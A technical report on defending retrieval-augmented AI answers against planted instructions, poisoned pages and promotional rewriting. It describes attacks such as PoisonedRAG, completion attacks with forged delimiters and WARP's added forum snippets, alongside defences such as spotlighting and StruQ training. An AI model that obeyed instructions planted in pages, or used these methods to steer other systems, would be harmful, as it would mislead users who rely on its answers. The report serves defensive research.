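# Defending AI answers built on retrieved pages: separating instructions from sources and limiting what one source can decide

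## How retrieved pages can steer an AI answer

Many AI services search for relevant text before they answer, including ChatGPT's search mode, the AI Overviews above Google's search results and the assistants that companies run over their own documents. Software puts the retrieved text into a language model's input, and the model writes a reply from it. Engineers call this technique retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and the reply is a retrieval-augmented answer. In this report, a page is any item the search returns, whether a web page, a document or a passage from one, and the answering model is the language model that reads the pages and writes the reply.

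Retrieval gives a model facts newer than its training data and makes it invent fewer. But it lets anyone who can publish a page write part of the model's input, without access to the model, the service or the user. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) lists several ways an attacker could do this: editing Wikipedia, posting fake news, hosting a malicious website or, as an insider, adding to a company's private document store.

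Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) opened this line of research with *Not what you've signed up for*. They argued that an attacker could affect users remotely through any text an application fetched, and they demonstrated this on test applications and on real systems such as Bing Chat, then Microsoft's search chatbot. They called the technique indirect prompt injection because the instruction reaches the model inside fetched content, without anyone typing it in.

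### From question to citation

The details differ between services, but most follow roughly the same six steps.

1. Query. The service turns the user's question into one or more search queries, often rewording it.
2. Retrieval. A retriever scores the pages in its collection against the query and keeps the best matches. Some retrievers count shared words. Others use an encoder, a small model that turns a text into a list of numbers (an embedding), and score a page by how close its numbers lie to those of the query.
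3. Reranking. A slower and more careful model rereads the shortlist and reorders it. Some services skip this step.
4. Assembly. Software pastes the top k pages, often five or ten, into a template together with the operator's instructions and the user's question.
5. Answer. The answering model reads the assembled text and writes a reply.
6. Citation. The service attaches links to the pages that the reply supposedly rests on.

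A page can affect an AI answer only if it is retrieved, kept after reranking and included in the text given to the model. This selection depends mostly on a relevance score, which measures how well the page matches the question, not whether the page is true.

### One stream of tokens

On paper the answering model has three separate inputs. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, write the answer R as

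R = LLM(p, q, E(q, D))

where p is the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), q is the user's question and E(q, D) is the set of pages in the collection D that best match q. In practice software joins all three into one text first. The template that Zou and colleagues used opens by telling the model that it is a helpful assistant. It then asks for a short answer based on the contexts below, or an admission that they do not contain one. After that come the retrieved pages, and then the question.

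The model receives this text as a sequence of tokens, which are numbered word fragments. A fragment has the same number whether it comes from the operator's instructions or a stranger's web page. Headings, line breaks and special markers can separate the two, but these are also tokens, and how strongly they affect the model's output depends on how developers trained it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) traces the whole vulnerability to applications mixing instructions and third-party text in one context with no reliable way to preserve the boundary between them.

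The format in which pages enter the context also affects whether a model follows instructions planted in them. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages containing real planted instructions. When pages were reduced to plain text, compliance reached 8% for smaller models. When the input kept the page's structure, so that a hidden comment still looked like a comment, compliance was between 0.2% and 1.1%. A service that strips pages to plain text to save space may be removing a simple protection.

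### An invented example: two water filters

Suppose a user asks which of two water filters, A or B, removes more lead. The filters and the pages are invented. The service retrieves ten pages:

| Pages | What they are | Favour | Basis of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Four independent tests | A | Each tester's own measurements |
| 5 | Website of B's maker | B | The maker's figures |
| 6–8 | Three affiliate reviews, whose authors earn a commission on sales | B | The maker's figures, repeated |
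| 9 | Forum thread, also carrying a planted instruction | B | Forum users' statements |
| 10 | General page that names neither filter | Neither | None |

Page 9 contains a planted instruction for any AI system reading the thread to recommend B, whatever the other pages contain. A careful person would answer A. A model that only counted pages would find five for B and four for A, even if it ignored the instruction.

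### Three kinds of manipulation

A planted instruction is text in a page that an attacker wrote for the model to obey. The remedy is to separate instructions from sources, so the model treats everything in a page as material to read and never as an order. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, define prompt injection as getting a model or application to treat content an attacker controls as instructions. They recommend defending against attackers who control outside content with labels showing where text came from, lists of approved sources, isolation of the fetched text, filtering at retrieval, and tight limits on what the model may do.

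Planted instructions are already on the public web, though they are rare. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion URLs from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and confirmed them on 9,676 pages, or about eight in a million. They searched for known phrasings, so they will have missed some. Two other data sources brought the total to 15,300 instances. Only about 1,500 of those were meant to manipulate reputations; many others were meant to protect a site's data or catch AI crawlers. About 70% were in parts of the page that browsers don't display. One template, found on 540 pages of a single host, contains an instruction to treat the page as the authority on its topic and distrust every other source. Such an instruction is meant to stop the model from comparing sources as well as to dictate its answer.

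Planted evidence is a false or misleading claim that an attacker puts where the system will retrieve it. If B's maker had made up its figures, pages 5 to 8 would all carry planted evidence. Teaching the model to ignore commands does not help here, because the pages contain no commands and the service is meant to use their claims. A designer has to limit how much any one page can affect the answer, compare pages, and notice that the three reviews have the same origin as the maker's website.

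Comparing sources can help even when one contains planted instructions. The security company Zscaler found a site that impersonated DeBank, a cryptocurrency service, and contained hidden text telling AI agents to treat the site as genuine. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that two of the 26 models Zscaler tested rated the fake site as legitimate, but none did when they were also given the genuine site.

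Promotional rewriting is the hardest of the three to call an attack. Someone rewords a page so that answer services cite it more often, often without adding a false statement. The industry calls the general practice generative engine optimization (GEO), and researchers call the abusive form malicious GEO. If the affiliate reviewers reworded their pages to match how people ask about lead, a detector would find no command to remove, and a fact-checker might find no new falsehood. The designer's remaining options are to rank pages on something other than wording and to tell the reader that the reviewers profit from sales of B.

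### Two cases from 2026

In early 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, published an article on his little-read personal website that ranked technology journalists by how well they did in a hot dog eating contest he had made up, with himself first. Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking within 24 hours, as he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. His page contained false evidence but no instructions aimed at the AI systems.

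A Business Insider reporter then tried to take the title with her own page and failed. Germain guesses that his claim appeared on more pages by then, including his BBC article, which repeated the story to say it was untrue. If he is right, even debunking a claim can add to its apparent support. He also reports that readers seldom click the links under an AI answer and that the linked page sometimes doesn't contain the information at all, so citations do less to correct errors than one might hope.

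The other case is closer to the water filters because it involved a product. For an annual consumer rights broadcast in March 2026, reporters at China Media Group invented a smart wristband called Apollo-9, with impossible features such as quantum-entanglement sensors. *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) reports that they uploaded more than a dozen promotional articles to a GEO platform, and within hours two mainstream AI models were recommending the wristband to people who asked about wearable devices. (Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) reports that it took days.) China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026) describes reviews by fictional customers and endorsements by fictional experts among the material, so a model that checked whether sources agreed would have found plenty of agreement. ByteDance replied that GEO systems did not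 affect its chatbot Doubao, and Alibaba said they did not affect the core reasoning of its Qwen model.

Both cases concerned subjects that nobody else had written about, which probably made the AI answers much easier to steer. The services can do better on contested subjects with a lot of coverage. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested chatbots with false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the narratives. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

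### How researchers measure attacks and defences

The attack success rate is the share of attacked questions on which the attacker's goal is met. The definition of that goal varies by study. In the filter example, the goal could be for the answer to recommend B, mention B favourably or cite the forum thread, and the success rates for these three goals could differ widely. An evaluator also needs to know how often the service would recommend B without the attack, since B already has more pages in its favour.

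Exposure is the share of cases in which the attacker's page reaches the answering model at all. Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *SearchInject*, count a case as exposed when the page is among the first k that the system admits to the model's input. If the attacker's goal is never met by accident, the two measures are linked:

attack success rate = exposure × success rate among exposed cases

A defence can therefore work on either factor, and a gain in one is little evidence of a gain in the other. In a follow-up by Zhou and colleagues, all 104 planted pages reached two small answering models with no defence running. The checks confirmed no case in which a model carried out the instruction, though a few cases remained unresolved. A filter that blocked every planted page would have had no measurable effect on the answers.

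Clean accuracy is a system's accuracy when nobody is attacking it. It matters because a service could avoid all manipulation by refusing every question, but it would then be useless. The drop in clean accuracy after a defence is added measures how much the defence worsens answers for ordinary users.

The corruption budget is the number of retrieved pages that a defence assumes the attacker can control, written k' out of k. In the filter example, the budget is 1 out of 10 if the attacker is a forum poster. If B's maker works with the affiliates and the forum poster, the budget is 5 out of 10, and a simple majority of pages can no longer protect the user. Much of the disagreement about how well defences work arises because researchers assume different budgets.

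Certified accuracy is the share of questions that a defence provably answers correctly, whatever an attacker within the corruption budget writes. If a system has a certified accuracy of 60% at a budget of 1 out of 10 pages, there is a proof for 60% of questions that no single page can make the answer wrong. For the other 40% there is no proof either way, and a real attack might still fail. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on accuracy under any attack within the budget, while a measured attack success rate covers only the attacks that somebody tried.

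### PoisonedRAG, the standard test attack

In PoisonedRAG, an attack that Zou and colleagues published in February 2024, the attacker picks a question and a false answer, then plants a few short texts in the collection. The attacker cannot read the collection or query the answering model, and in the harder version has no access to the retriever either. Most researchers who have since proposed defences against planted evidence have tested them on this attack.

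Zou and colleagues derived two conditions that a planted text must meet. Under the retrieval condition, the text must resemble the question closely enough to rank among the top k results. Under the generation condition, the answering model must give the false answer when given only that text. The two can conflict because a text can resemble the question perfectly without making any claim, so they build each text from two parts, one for each condition.

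Their comparisons show that both parts are needed. On Natural Questions, a set of questions with answers in Wikipedia, texts that only repeated the question filled all the retrieved places but succeeded 3% of the time. Texts with only the false passage filled about half the places and succeeded 69% of the time. Texts with both parts filled 96% of the places and succeeded on 97% of questions.

The main experiment used 100 factual questions from each of three datasets. For each question, the attacker planted five texts in a collection of 2.7 to 8.8 million clean ones, and the system retrieved five texts. With Google's PaLM 2 as the answering model, the attack succeeded on 97% of questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS-MARCO. Without the attack, the same system answered 70%, 80% and 83% correctly. An attack counted as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere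 in the reply, even if the reply mentioned it only to reject it. When the researchers read the replies themselves, the success rates changed only a little. GPT-4's, for example, fell from 97% to 92%.

Simple countermeasures did not help much. Rewording the question before the search lowered the attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 97% to 87%. Removing exact duplicates changed nothing, because each planted text had its own wording. Screening for unnatural text failed because a language model had written the false passages in fluent prose. Retrieving 50 texts, so that only about a tenth were planted, worked better, but the attack still succeeded 41% of the time on HotpotQA.

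The headline numbers come from experiments with five planted texts and five slots for retrieved texts, so the attacker usually wrote nearly everything the model read. In the filter example, that would mean removing all four independent tests. The 97% success rate shows that an attacker can easily control what is retrieved, but it is much weaker evidence about what a model does when it reads honest pages alongside false ones.

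Zhang and colleagues reran the attack in 2025, first on the original Natural Questions collection and then with more texts containing the correct answer added. On the original collection, the attack succeeded 62% of the time, with GPT-4o-mini judging whether the reply gave the false answer. The different scoring rule probably explains only part of the gap from the earlier 97%, because the earlier hand check agreed closely with the automatic count. Success fell to 11% with a medium addition of correct texts and to 3% with a large one, as the planted texts' share of the retrieved texts dropped from 96% to 48% and then 19%.

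Their results also reversed the ranking of the two attacks. Zou and colleagues had found planted instructions less effective than PoisonedRAG, which plants false evidence, with success rates of 62% and 97% on Natural Questions. In the retest, planted instructions reached 94% and PoisonedRAG 62%. It seems unwise to treat either kind of attack as the lesser threat based on one experiment.

Later attacks have also needed fewer pages. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduces CorruptRAG, which plants a single text per question and, in its own experiments, outperforms earlier attacks. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, one of its two variants still succeeded on 20% of questions in the most heavily enriched version of Natural Questions, compared with 3% for PoisonedRAG. However, the retrieval scores there imply several planted texts per question.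 One planted text is the realistic case for an attack through a forum post or a single edited web page, and a defence that works only when the attacker needs a majority of the retrieved texts has not been tested against that case.

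## Choosing which pages reach the model

A service can first stop a planted page after the search returns results and before the model reads them. It can block a source, for instance by refusing every page from a site. It can demote a page in the ranking, so that other pages take the available places. Or it can quarantine a page, leaving it out of one answer without judging its publisher. All of these methods also remove some legitimate pages, and users rarely find out what they missed.

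### What search already filters out

Website owners have tried to cheat search rankings for decades, a practice called black-hat search engine optimization (SEO). *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these techniques work on nine AI search products, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. The researchers collected 1,000 real websites that had reached Google's top 50 results this way. Some stuffed their text with popular search terms, some showed search engines a different page from the one visitors saw, and some belonged to link farms, which are networks of poor sites that link to each other to look important. The researchers ran the matching queries three times on each product and counted an attack as successful if the answer listed the site among its references. The products blocked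 99.78% of the attacks, mostly because the site never appeared in their search results.

That figure probably overstates how well the products protect against spam. The researchers picked each site because it ranked well on Google for one exact query, and almost any other search would miss many such sites. When they fed the products' reworded queries back into Google, 98% no longer brought up the site. A legitimate page that ranks well for one phrasing might also disappear with another, so part of the protection may not come from recognising spam. ChatGPT ran no search for 76% of the queries, usually because it mistook the query for a statement. The tests also used old models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5.

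Chen and colleagues then tried seven tactics aimed at AI search products. They built 450 test websites for invented brands and asked the products for recommendations from those sites only. Splitting the text into shorter paragraphs and including guesses at how the product would reword the user's question worked best on most products. On Perplexity, sites with shorter paragraphs made up 28% of the test sites retrieved, compared with 7% for sites with no optimisation. Because these figures are shares of the successful attacks, they measure how the tactics compare with each other, but not how often any of them would succeed on the open web.

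The AI products also tended to favour well-known sites. ChatGPT's share of links to high-ranking domains was nearly 50% higher than Google's. Chen and colleagues say this preference keeps out spam, but warn that it makes reputable sites more attractive targets for abuse, for example through their comments.

### Scoring pages for planted instructions

SearchInject, the system by Zhou and colleagues, is a filter designed for pages that carry planted instructions. It goes down the first 100 search results in order and computes three numbers for each page:

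- r, the page's relevance to the question according to the retriever
- a, the strength of search-abuse cues, such as question words crammed into the title, repetition, text shared with other pages and suspicious markup
- i, the likelihood that the page contains an instruction, judged from its words, word pairs and short runs of characters

It then combines them into a risk score:

s = σ(b + β₁r + β₂a + β₃i + β₄ar + β₅ir)

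The weights b and β are learned from training examples, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The products ar and ir let the same warning sign count differently on a highly relevant page than on a marginally relevant one. Zhou and colleagues did not test a version without these products, so it is unclear whether they help.

SearchInject skips any page whose score is above a threshold and moves on to the next result until it has accepted ten pages or the list runs out. The model therefore still gets ten sources if enough pages pass, but replacing skipped pages can also let in a planted page that ranked below the top ten.

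The researchers set the threshold using 154 questions reserved for that purpose. They chose 0.974, the value that caught the most planted pages while quarantining no more than 0.5% of clean ones. At that threshold, the filter caught 80% of the planted pages.

The main test used 300 further questions and a collection of 5,183 scientific abstracts. For each question, the researchers built four planted pages: one with the question's terms stuffed into its title, a "doorway" page that opened with a summary tailored to the question, a near copy of a relevant abstract with an instruction added, and a page with search terms hidden in its metadata. With BM25, a standard formula that ranks pages by the words they share with the question, exposure fell from 94.1% to 15.8% of the 1,200 cases. Two other retrievers gave similar reductions. Because the four cases for each question are related, the researchers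 treated only the 300 questions as independent and estimated that the true reduction under BM25 was between 63 and 94 percentage points.

The filter lowered a standard measure of ranking quality, which runs from 0 to 1, by at most 0.002 on ordinary searches. It missed its target for clean pages, quarantining between 0.59% and 0.65% of them in the test, or about one in 160. Zhou and colleagues add that an average like this could hide the repeated quarantine of one publisher. Quarantine also removes the whole page, so in the water filter example, catching the forum thread would remove the honest users' statements along with the planted instruction.

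Screening on only one kind of warning sign worked less well than the full filter. Screening on search-abuse cues reduced average exposure to 14%, about as far as the full filter did, but lowered ranking quality by 0.11. Screening on instruction likelihood barely harmed the ranking but left exposure at 42%. The comparison is rough because the versions quarantined different shares of clean pages.

These results don't show that fewer answers were hijacked. In the follow-up, SearchInject removed the planted page from 83 of 104 inputs, but there were no confirmed hijacks to begin with, so the test could not show a reduction. The pages that get through a filter are also not a random sample. Doorway pages remained exposed in 21% to 23% of cases, and with one retriever, half the planted requests phrased as ordinary questions about sentiment still reached the model. If models follow natural-sounding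 requests more readily than blunt ones, successful attacks will fall by less than exposure does. A service would still need other protection against the pages that get through, such as a model trained to ignore commands in them.

The test contained no adaptive attacks either. Zhou and colleagues fixed the planted pages in advance, and the filter had seen all four constructions in training, though not the test questions or the kinds of instruction. An attacker who knew how the filter worked could keep rewording a page until its score dropped below the threshold, and the 15.8% figure is weak evidence of how often that would work.

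### Pages padded to match a question

Two other defences work inside the retriever, before any check for instructions. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker whose page the retriever would not normally return for a question. The attacker adds or rewrites text to move the page's embedding, the list of numbers that the retriever compares, closer to the question's.

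RAGPart is meant to dilute the added text. It splits each page into N fragments, computes an embedding for each fragment, and averages the embeddings for every combination of k fragments. If N is 5 and k is 3, each page has ten averaged embeddings. The retriever runs one search for each combination and keeps the pages that appear most often in the results.

If an average misleads the retriever only when at least two of its three fragments contain the attacker's text, the majority vote should work when the attacker has altered two of the page's five fragments, because only three of the ten averages are misleading. It should fail when the attacker has altered three fragments, because seven of the ten are misleading. The protection therefore depends on the added text staying in a small part of the page, and an attacker who writes the whole page can avoid that limit.

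RAGMask looks for the added text directly. It retrieves more pages than it needs, hides one short stretch of each page at a time, and measures how much the page's similarity to the question drops. It deletes any stretch that causes a drop larger than a set amount, then ranks the pages again and keeps the best.

Pathmanathan and colleagues count an attack as successful when the retriever returns at least one of the attacker's pages, which is close to what this report calls exposure. They did not measure whether answers changed. In their hardest test on Natural Questions with the Contriever retriever, a language model had reworded the attacker's pages to fit the questions. RAGPart reduced the attack's success rate from 91% to 6%, and RAGMask reduced it to 8%.

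The defences made retrieval worse even without an attack, although the abstract describes them as preserving utility. Contriever found at least one correct page for 78% of questions with no defence, 69% with RAGMask and 54% with RAGPart. With another retriever, ANCE, RAGPart reduced the figure from 55% to 18%. Few services could accept such losses on every question to stop an occasional attack.

RAGMask may do better than this suggests. The main results measure clean retrieval with a mask length of one token but attacks with a length of ten, so they do not describe any single configuration. In separate tests on financial questions, one configuration reduced attack success from 95% to 9%, while clean retrieval fell only from 74% to 71%. However, the main results give a baseline of 79% for what appears to be the same retriever, so the real loss could be closer to eight points than three.

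Neither defence can stop a false page that is naturally relevant. The researchers' example is a page stating that the capital of France is Berlin. It matches a question about the capital of France as well as a true page does, and it has no added text to dilute or delete. If the maker of filter B had invented its lead figures, its website would get past both defences for the same reason. Pathmanathan and colleagues argue that a system can deal with such pages only when it writes the answer.

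### Rewrites that keep the facts

Promotional rewriting is even harder to detect. If the rewritten page makes the same claims as the original, a fact-checker has to give both the same verdict, even if a model is far more likely to use the rewrite. Software can also screen for unnatural text by measuring perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts each successive word, but a good rewrite is fluent. In tests reported in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026), a perplexity filter flagged 15 of 616 rewritten pages, along with 252 honest ones.

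It is also hard to say what a filter should look for, because the statistics, citations and confident tone that help a page get cited are common on good pages too. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a shop that describes its phones as the best and cheapest because people search for those words. Traditional SEO treats matching the user's wording as good practice. To call this manipulation, someone might have to check whether the phones really are the best and cheapest.

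Li and colleagues' system, GEO Defender, learns from pairs of pages that differ only in that one has been rewritten, so they don't have to define manipulation. It combines a reranker that demotes rewritten pages with a set of written rules for the answering model.

To build the reranker, they froze a small existing one and trained an add-on to correct its scores. Each training example contains a question, an original page, a rewritten version of it and another honest page on the subject. Let π₀(d) be the share of the total ranking weight that the old reranker gives to page d, and π(d) the share that the corrected one gives it. The correction is

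r(d) = log(π(d) / π₀(d))

which is positive for a page that the add-on promotes and negative for one that it demotes. Training pushes r for both honest pages above r for the rewritten one. It also penalises any difference between the corrections to the two honest pages, so that their order relative to each other changes as little as possible.

A language model produces the written rules by comparing successful and failed defences. Some rules describe signs of manipulation, and others protect honest pages that share those signs. The service adds the rules to the prompt, so it doesn't have to retrain the answering model. Li and colleagues needed only 36 attacked examples to build both parts.

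The test of GEO Defender used 88 questions, each with ten web pages. One page per question was rewritten with each of seven GEO methods, giving 616 cases. The reranker passed five of the ten pages to the answering model, and an attack counted as successful if the answer cited the rewritten page. GEO Defender cut the average success rate across five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, from 50.3% to 6.2%. A general warning in the prompt about manipulated sources reduced it only to 47.0%. GEO Defender also gave substantial protection against the four rewriting methods that were not used in its training.

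The system retained 94.1% of "benign evidence", compared with 87.8% under attack with no defence. This measure counts citations to honest pages, as a percentage of the number in answers written before any page was rewritten. It doesn't show whether the same evidence survived, and for two models it exceeded 100%. A comparison by GPT-5.5 is better evidence that the defence did little harm. It rated about a quarter of the defended answers worse than those earlier ones, a quarter better and the rest comparable.

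Most of the benefit was available from either part alone, but at different costs. With GPT-5.5 as the answering model, the results were:

| Defence | Answers citing the rewritten page | Benign evidence retained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 89.7% |
| Reranker only | 10.1% | 98.8% |
| Written rules only | 10.4% | 78.0% |
| Both | 5.0% | 86.7% |

A designer worried about losing honest sources might reasonably stop at the reranker.

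Li and colleagues do not report how often the models cited the original versions of these pages, so the 50.3% does not measure how much the rewriting helped. The ordinary reranker admitted 345 of the 616 rewritten pages, or 56%, while random selection from the ten would have admitted half. A citation rate of 6.2% may therefore be well below the rate for the originals. In the filter example, an independent tester who hired a consultant to polish an accurate report could end up almost invisible, and the user would lose good evidence for filter A. The attackers in this test also did not know about the defence, and someone who did could try to write pages that the new reranker would rank highly.

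### Text added to a page worth reading

All these filters accept or reject whole pages, which works badly when an attacker adds a sentence to a page that the service has good reason to retrieve. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied this problem in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. Deep-research agents split a question into many searches and write a long report from the results. Across 176 questions on 11 topics, 17% to 23% of the pages that three open-source agents retrieved came from sites where anyone can post, such as Reddit and YouTube. The same few pages kept coming up for related questions, so the many searches did not dilute them as much as one might expect.

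The researchers call their attack WARP. They find a user-generated page that agents often retrieve on a topic, then add a short recommendation for an invented product or business. To avoid misleading real people, they altered the search results before the agent received them instead of editing live web pages. In the main experiment, they added about 13 words to one page's search snippet.

| Agent | Exposure | Reports mentioning the invented name, among exposed cases | Reports mentioning it, all cases | Reports citing the altered page, all cases |
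|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% | 60.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% | 55.2% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% | 34.4% |

According to the body of the paper, 38–51% of the generated reports mentioned the invented name in cases where the altered text reached the agent. The detailed results confirm this and show that the abstract is wrong to give the same range as the share of reports that cited the attacker's content. Over all cases, 22–37% of reports mentioned the name and 34–61% cited the altered page.

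The abstract also mislabels a second range, 30–53%, as the citation rate for an attack on an entire Reddit community. The matching results are again mention rates among exposed cases, from an experiment that added about 130 words to each of three full Reddit threads. Across all cases, the mention rate was 18–31%. These rates are still high for text that made up less than 4% of what the agents retrieved. However, all three agents used GPT-4o-mini, and a newer model might be less susceptible.

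Companies already do something similar. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reports that peptide sellers tried to influence AI answers by spamming a Reddit community for biohackers. In a follow-up experiment, Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech put 460 questions about supplements to Co-STORM and tried to make it recommend a compound that does not exist. It mentioned the compound in 10% of its reports. The rate was lower than in the main experiment largely because the questions were more varied and the altered text reached the agent in only 21.5% of cases.

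The effect of planted posts on live AI search tools also seems to depend heavily on the subject. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that these tools cite. Four tools cited the concept within a week, but the researchers' posts on other topics mostly had no effect.

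The Cornell Tech team tried to detect the added text, with little success. Perplexity filters failed because the altered snippets were more fluent than ordinary forum posts, so a filter that removed unnatural text would have removed the honest posts first. The team also considered having a language model screen each snippet, which would add 7–11% to the number of model calls if it covered only user-generated pages and 33–61% if it covered all pages. This defence is plausible, but the team does not report how many planted recommendations it would catch.

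Checking the finished report did not help either. Reports containing the invented name were more similar to clean reports on the same question than clean reports on related questions were to each other. This comparison favours the attacker, because two answers to the same question should be similar anyway. But a real service would have no clean report to compare with, and adding one recommendation changes very little of the text.

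Blocking user-generated sites stopped the attack because the agent never saw the altered pages. The researchers blocked eight large platforms for Co-STORM and reran all 176 questions. The average quality score, which a language model gave on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 4.30 to 4.26. The agent didn't search for replacements, so the average number of pages retrieved fell from 12.5 to 10.2 and the number of citations from 14.9 to 12.9. The researchers conclude that blocking degrades the reports, but the loss they measured is tiny. They argue more convincingly that the score mostly reflects how well the model writes, so it would barely change if the reports lost first-hand accounts from people who have cancelled the contract or eaten at the restaurant. That seems right, but it also means we don't know how much blocking harms the reports.

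At least one commercial service, OpenAI's Deep Research, already relies very little on such sites. On the same 176 questions, only 3 of its 748 citations were to user-generated pages, compared with 12% of the citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research. A blocklist of eight platforms still lets through small forums, hacked news sites and networks of promotional sites. The researchers did not test a narrower rule, such as excluding forum posts for medical questions but allowing them for questions about restaurants.

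## Marking retrieved text as data, and training the model to respect it

Some pages with planted instructions will get through any filter, and some, like the forum thread in the water filter example, are worth keeping anyway. A service can label such a page as data, text that the model should read but not obey, instead of removing it. Adding a label takes very little effort but protects only weakly by itself. Training the model to respect the label works much better, although persistent attackers can still get past it.

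### Warnings, delimiters and spotlighting

The simplest measure is a sentence in the operator's instructions telling the model not to obey anything in the pages. Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft tested this in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). They generated 1,000 documents, each with a planted instruction to drop the task and reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents, the attack succeeded 50% to 60% of the time, and adding the warning made almost no difference.

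They then tried three ways of marking the outside text, which they call spotlighting:

- Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the document and tells the model never to obey anything in between. This roughly halved the attack success rate.
- Datamarking replaces every space in the document with an unusual character, so that the mark runs through the whole text. Success fell to 3.1% for summaries and 8% for answers to questions.
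- Encoding converts the document into base64, a standard way of writing data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols, and asks the model to decode it. Success fell to 0% for summaries and 1.8% for answers.

Datamarking did not lower GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four standard language tests. Encoding lowered them sharply because the model made decoding mistakes. GPT-4 handled encoded text well on most of the tests.

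For these success rates, the researchers counted an attack as a failure if the model mentioned the keyword but also wrote a normal summary. That strict definition makes sense for an attack meant to take over the whole reply, but someone promoting filter B would be happy with one approving sentence in an otherwise normal answer.

The model can also ignore a marker, and it isn't clear that spotlighting works by labelling the text. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version that inserts a marker every eight characters into emails before Google's Gemini summarises them. Google's experiments suggested that the markers worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger an attack. If so, the protection depends on how the attacker words the instruction, and the researchers expected it to work poorly in some languages.

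Delimiters no longer seem to help on some newer models. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) tested the delimiter form of spotlighting on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office, banking and travel tasks and encounters planted instructions to do something else. With Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, the agent carried out the attacker's action in 39.5% of attacks without the markers and 43.9% with them. With Nemotron 3 Nano, another open model, the rates were 11.7% and 11.4%. Datamarking and encoding may have kept more of their benefit, but designers should test them on the model they plan to use before relying on the 2024 figures.

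### Removing forged markers

An attacker who learns which delimiters a service uses can put the closing delimiter in a page and write an instruction after it, where the model expects trusted text. Hines and colleagues therefore advise against fixed delimiters and suggest choosing a new random marker for every request. If the marker has k characters from a set of N, an attacker's chance of guessing it is 1 in Nᵏ, or about one in 24 million for five characters from a set of 30.

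The positions of the marks should vary too, because marks that only replace spaces leave an instruction written without spaces unmarked. The choice of encoding also matters. ROT13, for example, moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so an attacker can write nonsense that becomes a readable instruction when the service encodes it. Base64 doesn't have this problem.

Some attackers forge more than a closing symbol. In a completion attack, the page contains a fake answer to the original request, in the service's own format, followed by what looks like a new request. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Llama-7B, an early open model from Meta, using an exact copy of the real delimiters. The paper counted an attack as successful if the model treated the planted text as a new instruction and printed a specified word.

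| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 96% |
| Quotation marks around the data | 85% |
| Warning before the data | 83% |
| One worked example of ignoring an instruction | 48% |
| Original instruction repeated after the data | 39% |

*When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that training teaches models to give more weight to text under a privileged label, so a page that forges such a label to pass for a message from the operator also gains more influence. The front end, the software that assembles the model's input, therefore has to remove anything in a page that could pass for one of its own markers.

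*Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (Alam, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that guards against injected instructions without changing the model. It deletes role labels that appear inside retrieved text, and it blocks a request if a page or user message contains a phrase from a list of typical override commands. In the researchers' test, it intercepted all 100 attacks and none of the 50 harmless requests, with a typical delay of 0.04 milliseconds. However, they wrote the test cases themselves and didn't check whether a model would have obeyed the attacks. The list can also miss commands that are worded differently. And because a match blocks the whole request, anyone who puts a listed phrase on a page could stop the service from answering questions that retrieve it.

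### StruQ: separate places for instructions and data

StruQ combines a stricter front end with training. The idea comes from database security, where programmers countered a similar attack by sending commands and user text to the database separately instead of joining them into one string.

The front end marks the boundaries with reserved tokens that have no other use. A page could contain text that spells one of these markers, so a filter deletes any it finds. The filter repeats until none remain, because deleting one marker can join the text on either side into another.

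The researchers then fine-tune a base model, which has not yet learned to follow instructions, so that it learns to follow only those in the instruction part. They leave half of the training examples unchanged. In the other half, if an example has a data part, they add an instruction from another example to the end of it, sometimes after a fake answer. For example, if the real instruction is to decide whether an email is a sales pitch, the data part would contain the email followed by an unrelated request, and the target reply would only classify the email. Because the added instructions come from the same collection as the real ones, the model can't learn to recognise them by style and has to rely on where they appear.

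With this training, no hand-written attack succeeded more than 2% of the time. Completion attacks with slightly altered markers, which the filter mostly let through, succeeded at most 1% of the time. The model's general quality hardly changed.

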